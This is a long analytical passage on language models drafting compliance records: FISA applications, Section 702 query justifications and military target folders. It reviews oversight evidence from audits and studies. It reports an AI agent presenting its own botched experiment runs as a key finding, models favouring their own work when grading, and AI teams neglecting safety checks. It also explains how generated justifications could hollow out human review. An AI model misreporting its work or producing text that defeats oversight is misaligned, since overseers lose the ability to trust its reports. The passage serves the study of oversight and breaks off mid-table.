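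*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. A review of medical trials in *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

Citations are a more promising kind of explanation, because a reader can follow them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to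 wrong ones.

When doctors had been right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so some doctors may have found the model's answer convincing first and then read the source generously. Even so, 8 of 23 is far below four in five.

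Trusting a supportive citation was sensible on average. The model was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions where most of the doctors found a supportive citation, and on 65.8 per cent of the rest. The habit fails when a source is real and relevant but doesn't establish the claim. In a strike file, a genuine imagery log might be attached to a claim about civilians that nobody could have verified from the imagery.

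Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) showed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to verify. They used maze puzzles, where anyone can trace the proposed path and see whether it hits a wall. A reader can check a statement that an analyst telephoned for a later image only if it comes with a call log. Without the log, a longer explanation mostly gives the reader more claims to accept unchecked.

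### Workload, haste and trust

Research does not clearly show that haste causes careless review. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier findings on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. Findings on workload, inexperience and trust are also inconclusive. In Skitka's experiment, the aid didn't make the work feel any easier, and students who had it were no better with the joystick.

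Haste also matters because a reviewer can check only so many drafts in a day. If opening the sources behind each draft takes 20 minutes, he can check 24 in eight hours. If 60 arrive, he will sign most of them without opening the sources, however sceptical he is. War adds pressure to produce more drafts. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that within about two weeks of a conflict's start, commanders have worked through their target lists and are demanding new ones.

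Reviewers may trust a better model more and so catch a smaller share of its faults. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose that one draft in ten is faulty and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the faulty drafts, so that three in every hundred drafts are faulty and get through. If a better model produces one faulty draft in a hundred, and its reviewers, who rarely see a fault, catch only 20 per cent, 0.8 per hundred get through. The better model is still the better choice, but its reviewers catch very few faulty drafts, so an agency shouldn't count their signatures as a strong second safeguard.

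Agencies could measure how often signers catch gaps by planting faulty drafts and counting how many the signers send back. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users' judgment.

### Who answers for the signature

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement also does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer objections to its software by pointing to the person who reviews the output.

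Green doesn't propose removing the person. He wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. The evidence requirement would suit a security agency well enough. Public approval is harder when the tool is secret, though a legislative committee might stand in for the public.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person in an automated process may serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as slowing the process down or giving the affected person somebody to hold responsible. A judge advocate who misses most factual gaps could still stop a strike that is unlawful on its face. That is a fair reason to keep him in the process, but his signature still isn't evidence that somebody checked the imagery.

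The cadets' results are a better reply to Green, since they suggest that oversight ability varies and that training may improve it. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment also did better with the model than without it. Green's critics can reasonably ask for AI-written records to be compared with records that tired people write unaided, rather than with perfect review. But both experiments measured whether people reached the right answer, and a compliance record also has to show that somebody did the check.

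In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that when something goes wrong, the person operating or reviewing an automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the system and the people who designed it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators who had limited control over what the machinery was doing.

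Someone who signs 60 drafts a day is in a similar position. The drafts carry the signer's name but not the names of the people who chose the software and set the quota. An obvious objection is that a signer, unlike a pilot with seconds to react, can refuse to sign. Few people mind when courts blame lawyers for filing invented citations, because the lawyers could have looked them up. Also, if an agency accepted "the model wrote it" as an excuse, nobody would be responsible.

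The objection is right when the signer had the time and access to check, but weak when he had eight minutes and no access to the imagery log. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions rather than with the operator. Blame may not even make signers much more careful, since imposed accountability had no significant effect on the pilots.

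### Review by another model

If people are poor at reviewing drafts, an agency may use a second model to review them. A model can open every source behind every draft, even the sixtieth of the day, and it costs very little. But the reviewing model may be prone to the same errors as the drafting model and so fail to catch them, especially if the two are the same model.

The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard for employees on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more biased.

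*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of Epoch's tests in which GPT-6 Astra failed to check its own work. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer with the same habit could mistake a gap in a strike file for a fact about the target.

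Appearance can mislead an automated judge too. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a bathroom design task in which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. The center built an AI judge that opens the delivered files as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

Adding more models may also lead each one to leave the check to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, they had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the software to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep average costs under $1,000 a patient, but doing both was impossible. Each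 team had one manager and eight programmers, each assigned part of the program.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Two other models had gaps of about 35 points, and two weaker models had almost no gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An agency therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability or from how the model behaves alone.

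Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. Controlling for those three behaviours removed 84 per cent of the estimated gap. In the news task, however, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

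The researchers tried several remedies that resembled ordinary office review. They paired each programmer with a reviewer, had programmers review one another, sent everything to the manager for approval, and told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap, and a group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Either measure alone helped less consistently.

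In a strike file, one agent might summarise the intelligence, another estimate the damage and a third write the legal analysis, with none of them responsible for checking that anybody looked at recent imagery. Giving a lead agent that responsibility and access to every file is the obvious thing to try. The evidence for this is still narrow, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Their tasks also required agents to trade safety against cost or popularity rather than verify what somebody else had done.

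## Surveillance applications and the files that support them

For more than twenty years, the FBI's applications for secret wiretaps have had some of the safeguards that people now suggest for AI drafting. The agent has to find a document supporting every fact, a supervisor has to check each fact against its document, and both sign a form. In early 2020, auditors reviewed the files for 25 applications, all written without a language model, and found unsupported or doubtful statements in every one.

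### From the agent to the judge

An FBI agent who wants to secretly surveil an American suspected of working for a foreign power first fills out a request form that sets out the facts and explains why the surveillance is justified. Supervisors, FBI lawyers and headquarters managers approve the form. A lawyer at the Department of Justice (DOJ) then uses it, along with anything else the agent supplies, to draft the application under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes these steps.

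The agent also compiles the Woods file, using the most authoritative document available for each statement. If the application relies on an informant, the agent who handles that informant or another authorised person must confirm the application's statements about the informant's reliability. The agent preparing the application then signs a form affirming that every statement is accurate and documented. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form, and a headquarters manager verifies any facts that only headquarters can check.

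The FBI's director or deputy director certifies the purpose of the surveillance, and the attorney general or another senior official approves the application. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone line or premises in question. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the FBI can ask to renew it. No opposing lawyer is present, so the judge relies on the government's assurance that the facts are sound. The target of a FISA order generally gets no chance to challenge it in court later, though the target of an ordinary criminal wiretap may.

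The Justice Department lawyer who writes a FISA application relies on the case agent for the facts. Until July 2021, a headquarters manager vouched for those facts to the court, typically relying on a signed form rather than detailed knowledge of the case. Case agents have since taken over that job. A model that drafted applications would replace the lawyer, who at least has to ask the agent about anything missing from the request form.

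### The Carter Page applications

The FBI introduced Woods files in 2001 to make its surveillance applications "scrupulously accurate", after the surveillance court raised concerns about errors in 75 of them. The files' best-known failure involved Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the inspector general reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications to watch him, one original and three renewals.

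One error was in the description of Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose reports the FBI relied on. The applications overstated how much of his information the FBI had corroborated and falsely implied that prosecutors had thought his earlier reporting reliable enough to use in court. Steele's handling agent should have approved this description, but nobody showed it to him. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the agent later told investigators that he would not have approved it. The gap in the file therefore reflected a skipped check that would have changed what the judge read.

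In the renewal applications, the FBI continued to rely on Steele's reports even though his main source had told it things that contradicted them on several critical points. A Woods file wouldn't necessarily have revealed this. If an application states that Steele reported something, his report is enough to support that statement, whatever his source said afterwards.

### The wider audit

The inspector general then looked at whether the Page case was unusual. His auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications concerning Americans, out of more than 700 that those offices had submitted over five years. Horowitz (2020) reported the first results that March in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The FBI couldn't find the original Woods file for four of the 29, and in three of those cases it didn't know whether one had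 ever existed. In each of the other 25 applications, the auditors found statements that the file contradicted, did not clearly support or did not mention. These 25 applications averaged about 20 such problems each, and the worst had about 65.

FBI policy requires agents to verify old statements again with each renewal, but some agents told the auditors that they had checked only the new ones. In one case, every renewal repeated errors from the original application.

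The surveillance court ordered the government to assess the damage. FBI lawyers went back through all 29 applications, looking for support in the Woods files and anywhere else in the FBI's records. The Justice Department eventually reported to the court 209 errors in 27 of the applications. It considered four of the errors material, meaning capable of influencing the judge's decision on probable cause. Some accounts give only two because the FBI announced that figure in July 2020, before a later filing raised it. The 2021 audit sorts the other 205 errors as follows.

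| Kind of error | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Statement departs from its source | 93 | The target returned from a country of concern; the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | A records review took place in November 2015; the document put it in July |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No support found anywhere | 17 | A relative of the target had told the informant something; the file showed only that the informant had told the FBI |
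| Wrong source named | 15 | Information came from public social media; it had come from an informant |

Another 209 statements, coincidentally the same number, lacked adequate support in the Woods file, but the FBI later found support for them elsewhere. The two groups add up to more than 400 failures to follow the procedure in 29 applications.

In its defence, the FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications it reviewed and flagged 64 of them, or 2.4 per cent. It considered 29 of the 64 to be minor errors in spelling or dates. The Justice Department also concluded that none of the 209 errors undermined probable cause in any of the 29 cases. The government was assessing its own applications, and the inspector general did not judge whether the errors mattered. He did object to FBI statements that focused on misspellings and slightly wrong dates, since most of the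 errors were of other kinds.

An error rate of 2.4 per cent is harder to accept in a surveillance application than in many other kinds of writing, because the person it concerns will probably never see it. This is even more so because the figure largely excludes omissions.

### What a Woods file could prove

According to the Justice Department, two of the 29 applications contained no inaccurate statements. One of these had no Woods file, and the other had a file with inadequate support for some statements. These two applications, and the 209 statements whose support turned up later, show that a missing or inadequate file doesn't prove a claim false. An inspector can't tell from the file whether the agent checked a fact and failed to file the document, or wrote it correctly from memory.

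A good file also proves less than it appears to, because the Woods procedures test whether the statements in an application are accurate and don't check for omissions. The auditors didn't look for omissions either, yet two of the four material errors were omissions. One application cited the target's statements of support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had made them to provoke the police. The other left out a required statement about an informant's reliability.

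The FBI's search for missing files shows how easily a record can be created after the fact. In March 2020 its general counsel told every field office to locate the Woods file for each application since January 2015 and to rebuild any that were missing or incomplete. That November the government told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of the files, but did not mention how many the offices had had to rebuild. The inspector general used the offices' paperwork to count at least 183 missing or incomplete files, including the original four, among more than 7,000 applications.

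Even that count looks low. It comes to about 2.6 per cent, and at that rate a random sample of 29 would include four or more missing files less than one time in a hundred. The auditors didn't choose their sample at random, so it may have included some unusually careless agents. But the field offices were reporting on themselves, and the inspector general treated 183 as a minimum.

Most of the explanations for the missing Woods files were mundane. FBI policy required agents to create the files but didn't say where to keep them or for how long. Some were probably lost when an agent moved to another office. Some agents "cannibalised" the file for one application to support the next, removing papers that the new one didn't need. A rebuilt file may still be useful because it shows that support exists now, but it can't show that anyone looked at that support before the judge signed the order.

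Routine inspections had a similar weakness. Government lawyers told field offices in advance which applications they would review, so that agents could gather the evidence. Horowitz reported that even with this warning, reviews found about 390 problems in 39 of 42 applications. The FBI deemed none of them material, but for the roughly 250 that its own lawyers had found, it had not consulted the Justice Department lawyers who were supposed to help decide whether problems were material. The Justice Department has since stopped giving advance notice.

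The auditors generally found the supervisor's signature on the form but no notes, no questions to the agent and no sign that the supervisor had compared statements with documents. The first 14 applications averaged about 190 factual statements each. At two minutes per statement, tracing all the statements in an average application would take more than six hours, so a busy supervisor might sign without doing it.

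### What a language model would change

A model could catch many of these errors. Of the 205 lesser errors, 188 were mismatches between the application and a document the FBI possessed. A model could compare all 190 statements with their documents, give the supervisor a list of the doubtful ones, and do the same at every renewal. It might also have flagged one of the material errors, in which an application said the target was using a financial account as of a certain date, although some of the evidence was several years older.

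This assumes that the model opens the documents. Given Smyth and colleagues' results, nobody should take that for granted, so the supervisor would need a log of what the model had opened. The Woods files in the audit were also on paper, ranging from well-organised binders to loose stacks. A renewal also needs fresh facts. A model can confirm that last year's bank record matches the sentence in last year's application, but somebody has to find out whether the target still uses the account.

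A model could also hide the gaps that led the auditors to the errors. The auditors found many of the 209 errors because they couldn't find a document or couldn't reconcile it with the statement. If an agent asks a model to complete the file, it may attach whichever document most resembles the sentence. An internal memo that repeats a claim from the last application would match the sentence perfectly but would not be evidence that it is true. Filling in the handler's missing approval in the Page case would have been even more dangerous, because an inspector who saw a convincing approval might not have thought to interview the handler.

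The inspector general recommended that supervisors leave better evidence of their reviews than a signature, but this remedy has also become weaker. It was sensible in 2021, when writing 190 notes on how each statement had been traced would have taken nearly as long as tracing the statements. A model can now write the notes in a minute. An agency that followed the recommendation by asking only for more text could end up with worse evidence than a signature, because more people would believe it.

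Other failures would be much the same with or without a model. An informant may lie, and the document recording the lie will support the application. The judge will still hear from only one side. If the agent omits a fact from the request form and the model is given only the form, the application will omit it too.

If the model could read the whole case file, it might find a fact that the application omitted. In May 2020 Justice Department lawyers began reviewing a sample of applications for material omissions, and officials described the work as useful but slow. A model could search thousands of pages for anything that helps the target and pass it to a lawyer before the application reaches the court. This is probably the most valuable use of a model here, because the Woods procedures don't include such a search. Some of the relevant material may be too sensitive for the case agent to see,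 so the agency would have to decide what the model could read and who would receive its findings.

### Searches for Americans under Section 702

Section 702 of FISA lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies without a separate court order for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves general procedures once a year. The agencies also collect the communications of Americans who write to or phone those foreigners, and FBI staff can later search the stored data for an American's name, phone number or email address.

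Under the rule described in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), anyone running these searches must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and use search terms narrow enough not to bring up much else. Before searching for an American, they must also write down those facts and, in most cases, get an FBI lawyer's approval.

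The FBI began requiring written justifications later than the NSA and CIA. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. The court also noted that the FBI, unlike the NSA and CIA, did not require staff to explain searches for Americans in writing, which made its searches harder to oversee.

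In response, the FBI began requiring a justification in 2019, but let staff choose one from a drop-down list of common reasons, such as that the American was the subject of an investigation. This resembles an AI-written justification because the software supplied the words and the employee only had to select them. The requirement did not stop the violations. The Justice Department reported violations in 2020 and 2021 that included searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

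In September 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a list counted as a written statement of facts. The FBI replaced the list with a blank text box that autumn. At first, staff could fill in the box after running the search but before reading the results. Since September 2023 they have had to fill it in before searching, so they can no longer use the results to explain the search.

Compliance then improved a great deal. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans between April 2024 and April 2025 and found that 127 broke the rules. Most involved typing errors, missing approvals or failures to narrow the search. The employee lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18 cases. A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a more recent compliance rate of 98.9 per cent.

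The improvement can't be credited to the empty box alone, because the FBI also stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, required lawyers to approve large batches, and introduced penalties for repeated mistakes. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's judgments about individual searches instead of making his own. He also warned that one good year didn't show the improvement would last, and that the FBI's internal audit office was understaffed.

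The number of searches also fell sharply, from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024 (Newsday, 2025), then rose to 7,413 in the year to November 2025, according to The Record. Some officials told the inspector general they feared that staff were now avoiding searches they ought to run and might miss a threat. Nobody has established why the number fell. If the paperwork is partly to blame, there is a fair case for letting a model help analysts who have good reasons to search but are put off by the form.

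### When software writes the reasons in bulk

A language model could restore the effect of the drop-down list while appearing to comply with the rule that replaced it. The employee would click once and get a paragraph that names the investigation, connects the American to it and cites the correct standard. In the earlier incentive calculation, the model would reduce the effort of faking a justification, which the empty box had increased.

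This matters most for batch searches. The FBI's old batch tool let staff search for many people at once with a single shared reason, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. The shared reason at least made the problem easy to see, since no single fact was likely to justify searching for 19,000 donors. Writing a separate reason for each donor, at two minutes each, would take about 630 hours, or 16 working weeks. A model could probably write them all in an afternoon, and could mention each donor's employer or foreign travel so that the reasons looked individual.

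An FBI lawyer now has to approve every batch. If she spent two minutes on each of the 19,000 reasons, she would need another 16 weeks. More likely she would read a few dozen, find them specific and well written, and approve the rest.

Software can also search without leaving a proper record. The inspector general found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main system had generated searches that the FBI did not track. Auditors can't assess whether a search was justified if they don't know it happened.

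The surveillance court has begun to address automation. A note in the Texas Law Review, *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, analyses the court's published but heavily redacted rulings. In 2023 the court let the NSA use software to sort and label stored communications without treating this as a search, provided that the software neither showed the information to a person nor acted on it. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that processes data on arrival but returns results only when an analyst asks for them. Software that did act on the information would fall under the search rules, and the court gave the example of an algorithm that put an American on a no-fly list.

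The note concludes that human analysts will have to keep making the searches, because current AI probably can't give a factual reason for a search before it has seen the protected data. This seems too optimistic. A model with access to the FBI's own investigation file could write a specific reason without touching the Section 702 data, and the reason might be right. The FBI's rule also requires the person searching to have a factual basis for believing the search will find foreign intelligence. An employee who hasn't read the model's paragraph has no such basis, but the log would look the same as if they had read it.

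Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* raises two further problems. Agencies generally have to delete Americans' information after five years unless a senior official determines in writing that it serves a foreign intelligence purpose. Models could draft so many of these determinations that the official's signature would mean little. The second problem is that many protections apply only when someone searches for an American by name or other identifier. If asked who is organising a protest, a model that searches by meaning could return an American whose name nobody had typed.

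The general rule on purpose and supporting facts would still cover that search. But the FBI's requirements for a lawyer's approval and a written reason would not apply, because they cover search terms that identify an American and the search would use none. Just Security presents these as risks and gives no example of an agency using a model in either way. The concern about search terms is more serious, because a model could get around the rule without writing anything false.

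### The law since April 2026

Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024, for two years. When that period ended, it passed a short extension to June 12, 2026, and then let the law lapse. Collection has continued, which the statute allows for as long as the court's annual approval lasts. Companies must still hand over the data, according to McDaniel (2026) in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The current approval runs until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

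In November, supporters of the programme were trying to renew it before the new Congress took office. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that one plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill. Opponents wanted major changes first, including a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. Under that requirement, a judge would review the justification for a search, which would help if she could see the evidence behind it. If she saw only a well-written application, she would be in much the same position as the judge in the Page case.

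The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search that the FBI labelled as being about an American, but only until April 20, 2026 at the latest. The department may have chosen to continue. If it has gone back to auditing a sample, it will read fewer of the justifications for these searches while AI makes them easier to produce.

### Warrants and MI5's data

A British case shows that a warrant can rest on a false assurance even when the facts about the target are accurate. The home secretary can approve certain surveillance warrants only if she is satisfied that the agency has proper safeguards for storing and deleting what it collects. In *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), two campaign groups challenged warrants granted to MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence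 agencies, found that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until 2019 because it had not applied those safeguards in one of its computer systems.

The tribunal found that MI5 should have disclosed the problem years before it did. It also faulted the Home Office, which had enough warning by late 2016 that the home secretary should have asked questions before approving more warrants. The tribunal declined to quash the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, citing the harm to national security.

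A Woods file for each warrant would have done little good, because the problem was an assurance about MI5's own systems that applied to many warrants regardless of the target. Officials have little reason to think about such a passage when they can copy it from the last application. A model would copy it too, and a second model that compared the new application with earlier ones would find them consistent. Somebody had to look at what MI5 was storing to discover that the assurance was false.

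## Legal review and approval in the targeting process

Before an American air strike, military staff propose the target, check it and estimate the harm to civilians. A commander then decides, with advice from a lawyer on the command's own staff. No judge approves the strike, and the file stays on classified networks, without even the limited outside scrutiny that a FISA application gets.

The public doctrine for targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Commanders must follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

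### What the law requires

Distinction means attacking only military objectives, never civilians or their property. A building that normally serves civilians becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Troops who move into a school can make it a lawful target. Once they leave, it may stop being one, and a description that was accurate last month would then support an unlawful attack.

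Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for weighing deaths against advantage, and under the doctrine a casualty estimate must not be the sole basis for judging whether an attack is proportionate.

Feasible precautions are practical steps to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, giving a warning where surprise isn't essential, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. Which steps are practical depends partly on the tools available. If software can find a newer image in a minute, a commander will have a harder time excusing a strike based on an old one.

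Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available when he decided, so the file is often the best evidence of whether he acted lawfully. But a language model can state the legal rules correctly without knowing anything about the target. In August 2021, according to Just Security, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children and an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car. Better legal writing would not have prevented their deaths, because the mistake was about the man and his car.

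### From target folder to approved list

Most strikes are meant to come from deliberate targeting, which can begin long before a war. Targets that turn up during the current day's fighting go through a faster version called dynamic targeting.

| Step | Document | Judgment behind it | What a model could write without that judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target development | Electronic target folder | What the place does for the enemy, and whether hitting it would help | A plausible account of the military importance of almost any building |
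| Vetting (optional) | Responses from intelligence agencies | Whether the place is what the folder says it is | An agreement that restates the folder |
| Validation | Entry on a list of approved or restricted targets | Whether a strike would fit the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement | A paragraph matching the folder's wording to each criterion |
| No-strike check | Result of a search of the no-strike list | Whether the list reflects how people use the building now | "No protected site at this location", based on an outdated list |
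| Collateral damage estimate | Estimate for each weapon considered | Who is likely to be there, and when | An explanation built on a guessed number of occupants |
| Legal review | Judge advocate's advice | Whether the facts support a lawful attack | A correct summary of the law with a conclusion attached |
| Commander's approval | Prioritised target list | Whether the advantage justifies the risk | Reasons for approving whatever is on the list |

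Target development ends when the folder holds enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. A companion manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), sets detailed standards for it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes some of the questions that staff must answer, such as how the enemy would react to losing the target. The manual also requires a folder to have "minimally populated" entries on collateral damage, and on the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose, before it is vetted. This was reasonable when an empty entry suggested that nobody had thought about the question, but a model can fill in every entry without anyone having thought about it.

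Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, pointed to the manual's bolded warning that poor diligence at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target if the staff may have misidentified it or if civilians may also use it. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, since analysts would have less time for the risky ones. Someone has to identify those, probably from the target's folder. If a model turned a hesitant description in the folder into a confident one, the target might never be vetted, and the file would contain no false vetting record for an inspector to find. Even when the agencies express doubts, those doubts don't limit the commander's authority to strike.

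The no-strike list covers places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Simple software can compare a target's coordinates with the list, so a language model adds little. Keeping the list up to date is harder. If the enemy starts using a listed building, the commander must have it removed from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it. The removal request is itself a compliance record, and a persuasive request strips the building of a protection that was meant to make people stop before striking.

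Analysts qualify to estimate collateral damage by taking a five-day course with 12 hours of practical exercises, according to an August syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The estimate relies partly on tested models of weapon effects, but also on the number of people in and around the target building, which is much harder to know. A guess at that number looks the same as a finding once it is in the form. The guess can also determine who decides on the strike, because strikes expected to exceed certain limits go to the defence secretary or the president.

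In 2018 the Pentagon dropped from its doctrine a cut-off number for expected civilian deaths. It maintains that its estimates are rigorous. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that such a number was a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about acceptable harm. Having to write a justification for the expected deaths can force the same conversation, but staff can skip it if AI gives them a finished draft.

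Commanders don't normally read through the folders themselves. Staff condense each folder into a brief, planners match targets with available forces, and the commander receives a summary of the plan. Language models are good at this kind of condensing, but it can easily leave out doubts. For example, a brief can omit the age of an image without containing a false statement.

The judge advocate reviews the choice of targets and forces for legal problems and must be "immediately available" throughout. The commander can then approve, reject or change the prioritised list, or delegate the decision. One approval may therefore cover a great many targets. Even after approval, the commander must keep checking and cancel a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

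### The Maven Smart System

Much of this work is now done with Maven. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew the following year after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

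Maven's computer-vision software marks possible targets on live video with a yellow box. In Pentagon demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on the same platform. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a 2024 Pentagon release that says Maven also helps the chain of command approve strikes. There is no public account of how a judge advocate's advice enters that process.

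The language-model tools include assistants that can draw on a command's own information. Another tool, Maven Logic, lets people who can't program build functions that run on a language model. A staff officer could probably use it to build a tool that drafts the legal part of a target folder, although CSIS reports no case of this. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, described other uses to Manson, such as interpreting an enemy's intentions and finding patterns in thousands of detections. An anonymous official told her that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

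Anthropic's Claude was the first model behind these tools. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude, a term that would have ended the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can run on other companies' models.

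The models in Smyth and colleagues' test differed widely in disclosing that they had left files unread, so an inspector who didn't know which model had drafted a target folder would have little idea how much to trust the model's account of what it had read.

### The claim that software evaluates legality

The report that Maven checks the legal grounds for strikes goes back to a Guardian article, *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026), published on 3 March. The article says Palantir's system ranks targets, recommends weapons and uses "automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike". The sentence about legal grounds cites no official or document.

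A Guardian editorial then repeated the legal claim in a sentence that began by crediting experts. The Decoder presented it alongside the Washington Post's reporting that the system had suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, which made it look better supported than it was. The Brennan Center's version, qualified with "reportedly", probably has the same origin.

The expert behind the headline, Craig Jones, who wrote a book about American and Israeli military lawyers, was talking about speed when he said that AI recommends targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought" (Fortune, 2026). According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials have confirmed the other functions, saying that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. Legal evaluation is also missing from the six basic capabilities in the Palantir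 documentation that CSIS reviewed, although Palantir did not present the list as complete.

"Automated reasoning" usually refers to software that derives conclusions from formal rules, a much older technology than language models. The Guardian may have meant that, or it may have used the term loosely for a model that writes out its reasoning. No one has publicly confirmed that the function exists, that anyone used it in Iran, or that its output reached a lawyer or the target folder. Until someone does, the claim is worth investigating but is weak evidence that a model has replaced a legal review.

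### How models choose targets

If a model judged strikes, its own tendencies would matter. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 in a simulated air war. Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. Each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. Some strikes hit purely civilian targets, and others hit dual-use targets such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten in each of three regions.

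| Model | Share of simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
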